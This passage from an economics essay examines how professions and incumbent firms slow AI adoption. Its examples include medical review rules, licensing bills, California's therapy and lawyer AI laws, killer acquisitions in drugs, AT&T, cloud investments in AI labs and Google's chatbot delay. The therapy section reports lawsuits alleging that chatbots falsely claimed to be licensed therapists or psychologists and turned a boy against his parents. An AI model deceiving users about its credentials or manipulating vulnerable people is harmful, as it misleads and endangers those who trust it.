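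The result also depends on how professionals are paid. Doctors on a salary, or in a practice that receives a fixed sum per patient, earn nothing more for an extra review and have to spend time on it, so in the model they push for too few reviews rather than too many. Researchers could test the model's prediction that, for the same AI, professionals who earn a fee for each review will resist autonomy more than salaried ones.

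The paper is theoretical. Fooken and colleagues use no data on adoption, and they write, "We do not attribute motives to particular decisions." Their model holds fees fixed and includes one organised group of providers, so no AI company lobbies against it. The hardest quantity to observe is the number of reviews that would be best for patients. If AI makes more mistakes than its developer admits, a review requirement that looks excessive may be the right one.

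### What radiologists supported and opposed

In June 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to Fooken and colleagues, the two bodies supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation, even if it only identifies normal scans. Because most screening scans are normal, such software could eliminate most paid screening reports, so the model predicts this opposition.

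The letter doesn't show whether fees influenced the radiologists. They argued that AI's performance was uncertain and might vary between sites, which was a reasonable worry in 2020. A more revealing test is whether professional bodies relax their position as evidence of reliability accumulates or keep finding new reasons for the same rule.

Mammography fits the earlier part of the model, in which providers spread an assistive tool too widely. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, and its use spread, although large studies in 2007 and 2015 found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate. Caution cannot explain why doctors adopted the software, but many of them may have believed that it worked, since the first of those studies appeared six years after the payments began.

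Medicare pays for one fully autonomous examination, in which AI checks the retina for damage from diabetes and issues a report that no physician reviews. Eye specialists lose little income if the AI mainly examines people who would otherwise have gone unscreened. In Denmark, where hospital doctors receive salaries, researchers studied whether software could reduce radiologists' workload by reporting normal chest X-rays by itself. Both cases fit the model, but neither is a controlled comparison, and the Danish study tested the software on old X-rays rather than in routine hospital use.

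### Whether an AI company can hold a licence

In November 2026 the AMA announced a policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes a more flexible position that the association had set out a month earlier. In that October framework, the AMA accepts that AI may take over clinical functions if it earns that authority through evidence. The framework uses the word "licensure" for this, but a footnote defines the term as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. The association would let AI do particular tasks while keeping the general licence for people.

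The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license the company that provides the AI. The latest version of its model bill, published in September 2026, would create a new kind of health care provider whose AI could "diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" without a human supervising each case. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

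Under the model bill, a company would first receive a two-year provisional licence, then a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The state therefore could not keep an applicant out by delaying, as an ordinary licensing board can.

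The bill also takes decisions away from the professions. Regulators could adopt a rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do only if two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor agreed. Other licensing boards could not restrict reliance on the AI at all. Mokyr described this kind of contest over who decides, and here the challenger is trying to move the decision to a body where doctors have less influence.

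The stated purpose of the institute's bill is to protect public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Bihorac replies that the bill itself serves the economic interests of AI companies. It would cap some damages for companies in its testing programme, and the physician each company names as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's output. A patient could still sue the company, because the bill recognises a provider-patient relationship. But a board can question and discipline a doctor over a decision, whereas it could only fine the company or revoke its licence.

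In its October brief on liability, the AMA proposes holding developers responsible for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgments they can meaningfully make. This would protect physicians from blame for software they did not choose. It would also help patients if a court could tell which of the three caused the harm.

Utah has gone further than either proposal by letting AI prescribe. The state already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews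 each one after it is issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Utah requires less review as evidence accumulates, whereas in the model a profession with influence over the rule would keep requiring more review than patients need. Even if the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 without a mistake, it is probably below 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner, where a rare mistake can kill.

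An Associated Press headline in July 2026 described doctors as wary of the renewal programme. Their wariness is some evidence against a purely financial explanation, because doctors often receive no fee for renewing a prescription between visits. However, a patient who needs a renewal may book a paid appointment to get one.

### Therapists in California

In California the main dispute was over psychotherapy. The state's associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioural health providers sponsored Senate Bill 903, along with a health workers' union. The bill would have stopped anyone from advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it, said that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". He also said the bill would protect professionals from being replaced by AI (So, 2026, *California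 pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

An early version of *SB 903* (GovBuddy, 2026) would have banned AI from detecting emotions, making independent therapeutic decisions, or judging how urgently a person needed care. The final text allows these uses with "review and approval by a licensed professional", which is the compromise that Fooken and colleagues' model predicts.

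There is strong evidence that patients needed some protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after months of using a chatbot intensely. She alleged that the chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. In another lawsuit, parents alleged that a chatbot had posed as a psychologist and provoked their autistic son against them.

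But many people who use chatbots for therapy have no therapist to replace. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to getting care, according to the committee. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. The committee cited a trial of 70 college students in which those who used Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, reported less depression after two weeks. It said such chatbots provide roughly half the benefit of conventional therapy, but its source for that comparison was a software company's blog.

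Woebot's closure suggests that a regulatory barrier can remove the wrong product. The company shut down its app, which had served about 1.5 million people, in 2025, citing the difficulty of getting FDA authorisation and competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Woebot was built and tested for therapy, so it had to satisfy the medical regulator, while general chatbots avoided that requirement by not presenting themselves as treatment.

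SB 903 would probably have had a similar effect. It exempted general guidance on well-being and self-help materials that do not claim to offer psychotherapy, so it would largely not have covered someone talking to an ordinary chatbot about loneliness. A clinic that used AI to assess new patients, however, would have needed a professional to approve each assessment. The bill would have protected therapists' title and their role in clinics, but it would have done less to address the chatbot conversations that had gone wrong.

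Professionals disagreed about the bill. The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed it unless legislators amended it, arguing that existing law already prohibited AI psychotherapy and that the bill would restrict tools that direct patients to care. TechNet, a technology industry lobby, complained that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" for intake tools while every county was short of staff. The final text partly met this objection by letting AI book appointments and score standard questionnaires without review, as long as a professional then interpreted the answers.

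This split is roughly what the model predicts when one party keeps the savings and another does the work. Hospitals save money if AI handles intake, while therapists may lose income. The health workers' union fits the model less well. It has filed a complaint against Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, over an algorithm that allegedly sorted mental health patients. The model predicts that salaried staff like the union's members have no fees to defend, but it doesn't account for the jobs they may want to protect.

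The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the licensing board's position on SB 903 as "support if amended". The bill would have let the board and similar bodies write and enforce the detailed rules. It passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed for an override, but California's legislature hardly ever overrides a veto. At least six other states, starting with Illinois in 2025, have restricted AI therapy.

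### Lawyers in California

On the day he vetoed the therapy bill, Newsom signed SB 574, a law on lawyers' use of AI. It bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgment, to AI (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). They must also keep clients' confidential information out of public AI systems and check the accuracy of what AI writes (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Arbitrators may not delegate their decisions to AI.

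The bill's main purpose does not seem to have been protecting lawyers' income. No outside group sponsored it, and the committee that examined it pointed to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had relied on false AI output. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* quotes Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, who called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. The firm answered that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce than separate court orders and bar opinions.

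California Senate Bill 574 restricts lawyers, so a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice does not break it. The barrier to a full AI lawyer is the older rule against practising law without a licence, under which Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI. An early draft of the bill would have kept an AI arbitrator already offered by the American Arbitration Association out of arbitrations based in California, according to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026).

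The fee model works less well for lawyers than for radiologists. A radiologist who finishes a report sooner still collects the whole fee, but a lawyer who bills by the hour and drafts a contract in one hour instead of five bills four fewer hours. Even assistive AI may therefore reduce her income unless she finds more clients or charges a fixed price. On that reasoning, firms that charge fixed prices should welcome AI sooner than firms that bill by the hour.

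### What supervision was worth for nurses

The professions can give reasons for requiring human review that have nothing to do with their income. AI may do worse in a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in its training data, and a reviewer can catch some of those mistakes. Courts also tend to protect a doctor who follows standard practice more than one who follows an AI recommendation and turns out to be wrong. A cautious doctor on a fixed salary would resist relying on AI for that reason alone. It is also easier to hold someone responsible for a bad decision when a named person has signed it.

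Reviews do not always work as intended, since radiologists may struggle to combine their own judgment with an AI prediction. Fooken and colleagues still include reviews that protect patients against uncertain AI in the number that is best for patients, and count only reviews beyond that number as excess. The question is how many of the reviews a profession demands would fall within that number.

Many American states require physicians to supervise nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and treat common conditions. Some states have relaxed the rule. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that prices fell when nurse practitioners could work more independently, by 3 to 16 per cent for a child's routine check-up, and that infant deaths did not rise. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that patients received more routine care, although Smith (2022) found no evidence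 that the number of patients changed.

Nurse anaesthetists provide a more dangerous service. Since 2001, states have been able to opt out of Medicare's requirement that a physician supervise nurse anaesthetists. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) compared hospital records and found no evidence that deaths or complications increased in the states that opted out. The nurse anaesthetists' professional association, which also had an interest in the result, paid for the study. Hospitals in those states may also have kept some supervision voluntarily.

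Other research is less favourable to independent practice. David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a physician. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources than physicians and their patients did worse. But in 38 per cent of random pairings of a nurse practitioner with a physician, the nurse practitioner did better, so the type of licence was a rough guide to skill.

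Together, these studies suggest that physician supervision made routine care more expensive with little measurable gain in safety, but that physicians' training mattered more in emergencies. This supports lighter review of AI for simple, repetitive work such as renewing a prescription, and closer review where patients arrive with unclear and urgent problems.

The comparison with nurses has limits. A nurse practitioner has years of training with patients and can lose her licence, and her mistakes affect only the people she treats. If thousands of clinics use the same AI model, one flaw can harm patients in all of them before anyone notices. But AI is easier to test than a nurse, because researchers can give the same model 10,000 old cases overnight and count its errors.

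Researchers could measure the value of supervising nurses only because some states dropped the requirement while others kept it. If every state required a licensed professional to approve every AI decision, researchers could not make the same comparison, and it would be very hard to prove the rule unnecessary, even if it was.

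## Incumbent firms that buy, hold back or absorb the new technology

A rich company can slow a new technology by buying it, without the law, licence or contract that doctors and dockers need. It may then sell the new product, shelve it or fold it into the old business. Its choice depends on how much of its present income the product would displace and on who else could bring the same product to market.

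### Why a monopolist gains less from inventing

Suppose a company has a market to itself and earns 10. A new product would raise its earnings to 14 but cost 4.5 to develop, so the company doesn't develop it. A newcomer that developed the same product would earn 5, for a profit of 0.5. The newcomer gains more, even if it is no better at inventing, because many of the monopolist's new sales would replace its old ones. This is the replacement effect, which Acemoglu and Robinson adapted to rulers afraid of losing power.

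Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved that a monopolist gains less from a cheaper way to make an existing good than an outside inventor would by licensing it to many competing producers. If the saving is large, the inventor can collect all of the new monopoly profit in royalties, while the monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one. With the numbers above, the inventor gains 14 and the monopolist 4. The monopolist also gains less from a small saving, because it makes fewer units than a competitive industry and so applies the saving to fewer.

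The result holds less reliably for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than a newcomer to introduce one, because it can set the prices of the old and new products together, while the newcomer has to compete against the old one. If the company in the example would earn 16 with both products, it would gain 6 from adding the new one, and the newcomer would still gain only 5.

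Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. He treated a firm that newcomers could challenge as closer to a competitive firm than to a monopoly.

### Why it will outbid a newcomer

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery allow a newcomer to enter the monopolist's market. The monopolist must therefore compare its profit if it invents the new product with its profit if someone else does. If the newcomer introduces the product, the monopolist keeps only 4 of its 10 units of profit.

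| What happens | Monopolist ends with | Newcomer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops the product | 10 | 0 |
| The newcomer develops it | 4 | 0.5 |
| The monopolist develops it | 9.5 | 0 |
| The monopolist buys the idea for 2 and shelves it | 8 | 2 |

The monopolist will pay up to 6 for the idea, and the newcomer will accept anything above 0.5. Both gain from a sale because competition would cut their combined profit to 4.5, compared with 10 if the product never appeared. Pre-emptive investment means buying or building a technology so that no rival gets it first. Gilbert and Newbery applied the argument to patents and concluded that a monopolist might patent inventions that it neither used nor licensed.

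Once the monopolist owns the idea, the replacement effect returns. Before subtracting the purchase price, the monopolist would have 10 if it shelved the idea and 9.5 if it developed it, so it chooses to shelve. But if the newcomer had already spent the 4.5 on development, the monopolist could earn 14 by selling the finished product. Customers would then get the product, though at prices set by a single firm. A buyer is therefore most likely to shelve a technology that still needs a lot of expensive development.

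Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes patents cannot be resold. Suppose a monopolist earns 14 if it holds the patent on a new product and 4 if a newcomer does, and that developing the product would cost the monopolist 7 and the newcomer 4.5. If patents cannot be sold, the monopolist would still race the newcomer for the patent, because 14 less 7 is more than 4. If they can be sold, it does better to let the newcomer develop the product and then buy the patent for, say, 6, which leaves it with 8. The sale avoids the wasteful race, but the monopolist still ends up owning the technology.

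The number of possible newcomers matters more. If another start-up can replace the one the monopolist buys, the monopolist has to pay again. Buying twelve start-ups at the lowest price of 0.5 each would cost 6, which is everything the monopolist stood to lose. The price would probably be higher, because the last start-up left could demand most of the 6 for itself.

### Drugs that stopped after the sale

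Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for shelved products in the drug industry, where a project needs years of costly trials, and where databases record its progress whoever owns it. They followed 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Other firms bought the originating company in 22 per cent of cases. In nearly a quarter of those, the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition by the same biological mechanism. They compared the progress of these "overlapping" projects before and after the sale with that of projects whose buyers had nothing similar.

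In a typical year after the sale, 17.5 per cent of the non-overlapping projects recorded some development, such as a new trial. The rate for overlapping projects was 13.4 per cent, which is 23.4 per cent lower. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the sale, so the buyers were not simply picking up projects that were already failing. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped for good as soon as they changed hands.

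The drop also varied as the theory predicts. It was about 36 per cent in markets with few competing drugs, and there was none in more crowded markets. It was smaller where the patent on the buyer's own drug would soon expire, since cheap copies were about to take that drug's profits anyway, although this result rests on a small sample. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the price at which a buyer has to notify the American antitrust authorities.

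No database records why a firm stopped a project, so Cunningham and colleagues inferred how many buyers meant to stop it from the start. They assumed that some overlapping purchases were made purely to end the project and that the rest were developed at the ordinary rate of 17.5 per cent. The average development rate for overlapping purchases was 13.4 per cent. If so, 23.4 per cent of them were killer acquisitions, made purely to end the project. Overlapping purchases were 22.7 per cent of the total, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 per cent of all purchases. Using the higher development rate of projects that nobody bought raises the share to 7.4 per cent. The two estimates give a range of 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year.

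The evidence is more direct in the case of Questcor, a drug company that had the only American drug of its type for infantile spasms, a rare and serious form of epilepsy. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under competition law, and Questcor's parent company paid $100 million to settle in 2017.

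*“Killer Acquisitions” Reexamined* (Barnett, 2024) collects the main objections to the claim that companies buy competing drugs to shut them down. A company may buy a similar drug as a backup and drop it when its own drug does better. Two drugs with the same mechanism may suit different patients and hardly compete. The buyer may stop a project but use its data and know-how to improve its own drug. Regulators also have to judge a deal before anyone knows the outcome, and a rule aimed at the 5 to 7 per cent of deals estimated to be killer acquisitions would catch many harmless ones.

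The backup explanation does not fit the timing well, because a company that wanted a backup would not drop it until it knew whether its own drug worked. Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether buyers reused what they had bought. The buyers' later drugs were no closer chemically to the acquired ones, and only 22 per cent of the acquired companies' inventors went to work for the buyer. Barnett fairly replies that these tests would miss clinical data and manufacturing knowledge.

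Barnett's strongest point is that the harm may be small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more drug projects a year would continue if overlapping purchases stopped. But most drug projects fail in trials, and the legal scholar Amy Madl, whom Barnett cites, puts the loss at no more than one approved drug a year.

In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) examined drug deals from 2014 to 2018. Of the 3,193 deals with enough information, 240 involved closely overlapping projects. In 89 of these, a project stopped without any clear technical or safety reason in public records. Those 89 make up under 3 per cent of the 3,193 deals, and the true number of killer acquisitions among them could be much lower. The researchers concluded that public information alone can't normally show whether a deal was a killer acquisition,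 because the evidence of motive is in companies' internal documents.

Buyouts can also encourage invention. According to Barnett, sales to larger firms made up 92 per cent of successful exits for venture-backed American start-ups between 2004 and 2019. In the example, a newcomer that expects to sell for 2 has four times the incentive to start as one that expects to earn 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the overall effect on welfare is unclear, but add that the prospect of a buyout may lead inventors to imitate existing drugs instead of looking for new ones, since incumbents will pay to remove imitations.

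### AT&T and the answering machine

AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, developed magnetic recording technology, so the company did not need to buy it. In *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), the historian Mark Clark reconstructed the episode from company records. The engineer Clarence Hickman built steel-tape recorders in the early 1930s, and by 1934 he had a machine in his office that answered his telephone and took messages.

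AT&T's managers kept the answering machine from customers because they feared that people would stop using the telephone for anything confidential if they knew a conversation could be recorded. A businessman might worry that a recording would be used against him in a contract dispute, and others might avoid discussing private matters. AT&T did sell a few specialised recorders that didn't pose this threat.

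AT&T's case shows the replacement effect with no newcomer to weaken it, because the company already earned income from calls and nobody else could offer them. The managers were probably wrong to expect answering machines to reduce that income, since the company can charge for a call that reaches a machine but earns nothing from an unanswered one.

AT&T controlled the telephone network and could keep answering machines off its lines. Its rules barred customers from attaching equipment made by others, and the government did not clearly overturn those rules until 1968. But AT&T could not stop others from developing magnetic recording. German engineers developed plastic tape coated with iron oxide in the 1930s, and American companies built recorders based on their work after the war.

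AT&T's managers objected to the answering machine because of what customers would do with it. The company's slow move to dial telephones had a different cause, since it had good reason to want the new equipment but was held up by the cost of changing everything around it.

### What happened when Bell's patents became free

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising the market for telephone equipment, which the company's local networks bought from its own manufacturing arm. The case was settled in January 1956 by a court order, known as a consent decree, that did not break up the company. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents without charge and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force.

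In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured the effect of the decree using patent citations, which identify the earlier patents an invention builds on. They compared other companies' citations of Bell's patents with citations of similar patents, matched by age, technical field and earlier citations. After the decree, citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent relative to the others, and small and young companies accounted for much of the increase.

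However, the increase was measurable only outside telecommunications. AT&T's local companies still bought their telephone equipment from its own manufacturer, so an inventor with a better switch had almost nobody to sell it to. Watzinger and colleagues concluded that free licences work only if the incumbent cannot also shut newcomers out of the market.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, because some companies may already have used Bell's ideas and avoided citing them for fear of a lawsuit. A free licence would have removed that fear. But the comparison with matched patents makes it unlikely that a general rise in invention produced the result, and more honest citing alone can't easily explain the difference between industries.

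### Cloud companies and AI laboratories

Training frontier AI takes far more computing power than a start-up can build. The cloud companies, which rent out data centres, had that power and the cash to pay for it. By January 2025, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amazon had committed $8 billion and Google about $3 billion to Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

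Cloud companies have co-opted AI more than they have suppressed it. They earn more when an AI laboratory grows, because the laboratory rents more computers from them. Microsoft had good reason to want ChatGPT to spread, especially at the expense of Google in search, where Microsoft was a distant second.

FTC staff examined the three partnerships using documents the agency had compelled the companies to provide, and reported in January 2025. In return for their money, the cloud companies received large stakes, rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted, exercise some control and exclusively supply particular services. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. They also shared technical and commercial information that other companies could not get.

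When a cloud company requires a laboratory to spend part of its investment on the company's computing, the stake costs the company less than the amount invested. If it invests 10 and the laboratory has to spend 6 of that on computing that costs the company 3 to supply, the net cost of the stake is 7. The requirement also makes it harder for the laboratory to leave, since it will have written its software for that company's machines.

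FTC staff warned that such deals could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, raise the cost of switching, and give the cloud companies an advantage over rivals. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and the agency's Republican commissioners thought parts of the report too speculative.

Owning part of a rival can weaken competition even when the owner has no control over it. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat, while selling its own competing Gemini models. If Gemini takes customers who would have earned Anthropic $100 in profit, Google loses about $14 of that through its shares. This gives Google slightly less reason to compete with Anthropic, though the stake is too small to make it stop.

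Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was clearest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all the employees threatened to go, and Altman returned within five days. The offer was credible because Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

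### How far the ties had loosened by late 2026

OpenAI's exclusive relationship with Microsoft ended in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's sole supplier of computing in exchange for the right to match other offers, and in October 2025 it gave up that right too. Under the October deal, Microsoft kept about 27 per cent of OpenAI and rights to its technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, which let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

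Google and then Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023, so it was never as tied to one backer as OpenAI was to Microsoft. In November 2025 Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Customers could then use Claude through the three largest cloud companies.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. According to its October 2026 filing, a trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock has the power to elect most of the board. The seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else, so no outside shareholder, including Amazon and Google, can outvote them on those matters.

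The pattern of investment and spending has not changed, though. Another Anthropic filing, on 2 November, disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and Amazon and Google had both agreed earlier in the year to invest billions more. Anthropic can play suppliers off against each other and raise money elsewhere, but it cannot do without the computing. The FTC's worry about exclusive control has therefore held up less well than its worry about dependence on a few suppliers.

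### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

Large technology companies have also absorbed AI start-ups by hiring their staff. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, describes the older "acquihire", in which a large company buys a start-up for its staff rather than its products. In the reverse form, the large company hires the founders and most of the engineers, pays for a licence to the technology, and leaves the start-up as a legal shell. Because the large company does not formally buy the start-up, the deal may escape merger review.

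In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, which had built a chatbot called Pi. It reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence. Inflection turned to software for businesses, and Pi, a competitor to ChatGPT, lost most of the people who could have improved it. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but allowed it, judging that Inflection had been too small a competitor to matter.

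Technology companies often discontinue products they acquire, but this is weak evidence that they bought them to remove a threat. Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, studied 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. In most cases the buyer discontinued the product under its original brand, especially if the company was young. The product might have failed, or the buyer might have wanted only the staff or technology, or wanted to remove a threat. Gautier and Lamesch could not tell from their data which explanation applied. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, found the same for AI products bought up to 2025 and thought the buyers were often after talent and technology.

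Engineers who move to a larger company can continue the same work with more computers, whereas a shelved drug candidate helps no patients. If most of the staff keep working on AI, the main loss is that there are fewer independent competitors. Researchers could apply the drug study's test by following the engineers and comparing their later output with that of people who stayed independent.

### Has a large company held AI back?

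Google is the best candidate for an incumbent that held back language models to protect its existing business. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2021 it demonstrated a fluent chatbot called LaMDA but did not release it to the public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA and wanted to release it, left that year and founded Character.AI. Google earned $162 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement.

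Either the replacement effect or concern about chatbots' mistakes would explain Google's caution. Chatbots often stated falsehoods confidently, which could do more harm to a company that people trusted for accurate answers than to a start-up. Executives told staff in December 2022 that Google was moving slowly because of the risk to its reputation. When Google demonstrated its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a factual error in the advertisement contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in its parent company's market value. Both motives come from having an old business to protect, so the delay alone does not show how much each contributed.

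Whatever the reason, Google's delay ended soon after a rival appeared. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened Bard to the public less than four months later. In August 2024 Google paid Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired Shazeer. By then it was showing AI-written answers above its search results.

The example shows why rivalry had this effect. Before a rival enters, the monopolist earns 10 by waiting and 9.5 by building, so it waits. After the rival enters, its earnings fall to 4, and shelving its own version no longer protects them. If building that version would raise its earnings to 9, it would gain 5 at a cost of 4.5, so it should build. Google's search revenue rose to $198 billion in 2024, so the loss it may have feared had not happened by then.

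Google also could not have bought every potential competitor. It had published the transformer, much as the 1956 decree had opened Bell's patents, so any well-funded team could build on it. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all had money to back a competitor and little search revenue to protect. Cunningham and colleagues add that when several incumbents would benefit from removing a newcomer, each has a reason to wait for another to buy it. Buyouts are even less effective against developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

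Holding back a technology is easier in a narrow market with one or two strong suppliers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, bought the start-up Casetext for $650 million in 2023. Casetext sold a cheaper legal research service and an AI assistant for lawyers called CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters developed the assistant and sold it widely, but closed the research service in 2025. CoCounsel was a finished product that gave Westlaw something more to charge for, while the research service competed directly with Westlaw.

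## Owners of content, platforms and power supplies

Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train it on content from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' own legal search service. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought summaries based on that content from a contractor. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed early in 2021, blaming the cost of the case. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

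An incumbent that cannot ban or buy a technology may own something the technology needs, such as a library of songs, a website with many customers or a connection to the electricity grid. It can withhold this, sue over it or charge for it. Thomson Reuters succeeded by refusing, but most such disputes end with a payment.

### When a refusal is worth making

In another invented example, a newcomer's product would earn 50 if it could use a publisher's catalogue. The table shows what happens if the publisher refuses.

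| Situation | After a refusal | Fees that would suit both |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer can use a substitute and earn 35. The product costs the publisher 10 either way. | Publisher loses 10, newcomer earns 35 | Anything up to 15 |
| There is no substitute. The product would cost the publisher 10. | Publisher loses nothing, newcomer earns nothing | Between 10 and 50 |
| There is no substitute. The product would cost the publisher 60. | Publisher loses nothing, newcomer earns nothing | None |

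In the first situation, the publisher gains nothing by refusing a license, because the newcomer competes with it anyway. In the second, the publisher could stop the newcomer but earns more by charging it. Refusing is profitable only in the third, where licensing would cost the publisher more than the newcomer could pay. Ross was probably close to the third situation, since it wanted to replace Westlaw.

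A newcomer will pay less for a licence when the owner's legal claim is doubtful. If the newcomer in the first situation has a 60 per cent chance that a court will let it use the catalogue for free, it can expect to earn 44 without a licence, so it will pay at most 6 for one. Owners therefore often sue before they negotiate.

The fee an owner can charge also depends on how many owners must consent. If a product needs the consent of ten owners, each can hold out for most of the profit. If it needs only one of the ten, competition between them pushes the fee towards zero. An AI developer can usually do without any particular novel, so a novelist negotiating alone has little bargaining power.

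### Two cents a roll

The player piano, which was common in American homes by the early twentieth century, played tunes from holes punched in a roll of paper. Roll makers paid composers nothing. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), Justice William Day ruled for the Supreme Court that they did not have to. He reasoned that a copy had to be notation that people could read, and people did not read piano rolls. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result but thought that anything that mechanically reproduced a tune's sounds ought to count as a copy, if necessary through a new law.

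The Aeolian Company, a leading maker of rolls, had paid for the publisher's lawsuit. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), it had signed long-term contracts with more than 80 of the leading music publishers, agreeing to take the case to the Supreme Court in return for the sole right to make rolls of their music. If it had won, every roll maker would have needed permission, which Aeolian already had from these publishers. It later signed a second set of contracts, which would take effect if Congress created the right that the Court had refused.

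Rival piano makers told Congress that a simple new right would give Aeolian a monopoly. They were willing to pay composers if every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms. Songwriters and record companies accepted this principle, although the record companies thought 2 cents was too much for a cheap record.

The resulting law, passed in March 1909, created the first American compulsory licence for music. Once a copyright owner had let one company put a tune on a roll or record, any other company could do the same without permission for a fixed 2 cents a copy, about 5 per cent of the manufacturer's price at the time. The owner could still keep a tune off rolls altogether, but had little reason to.

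The law left out composers of older music, because it covered only works published and copyrighted after 1 July 1909. It also left out foreign composers unless their own countries gave Americans the same right. The 2-cent rate did not change until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen about sevenfold, so it was worth less than a third of a cent in 1909 money.

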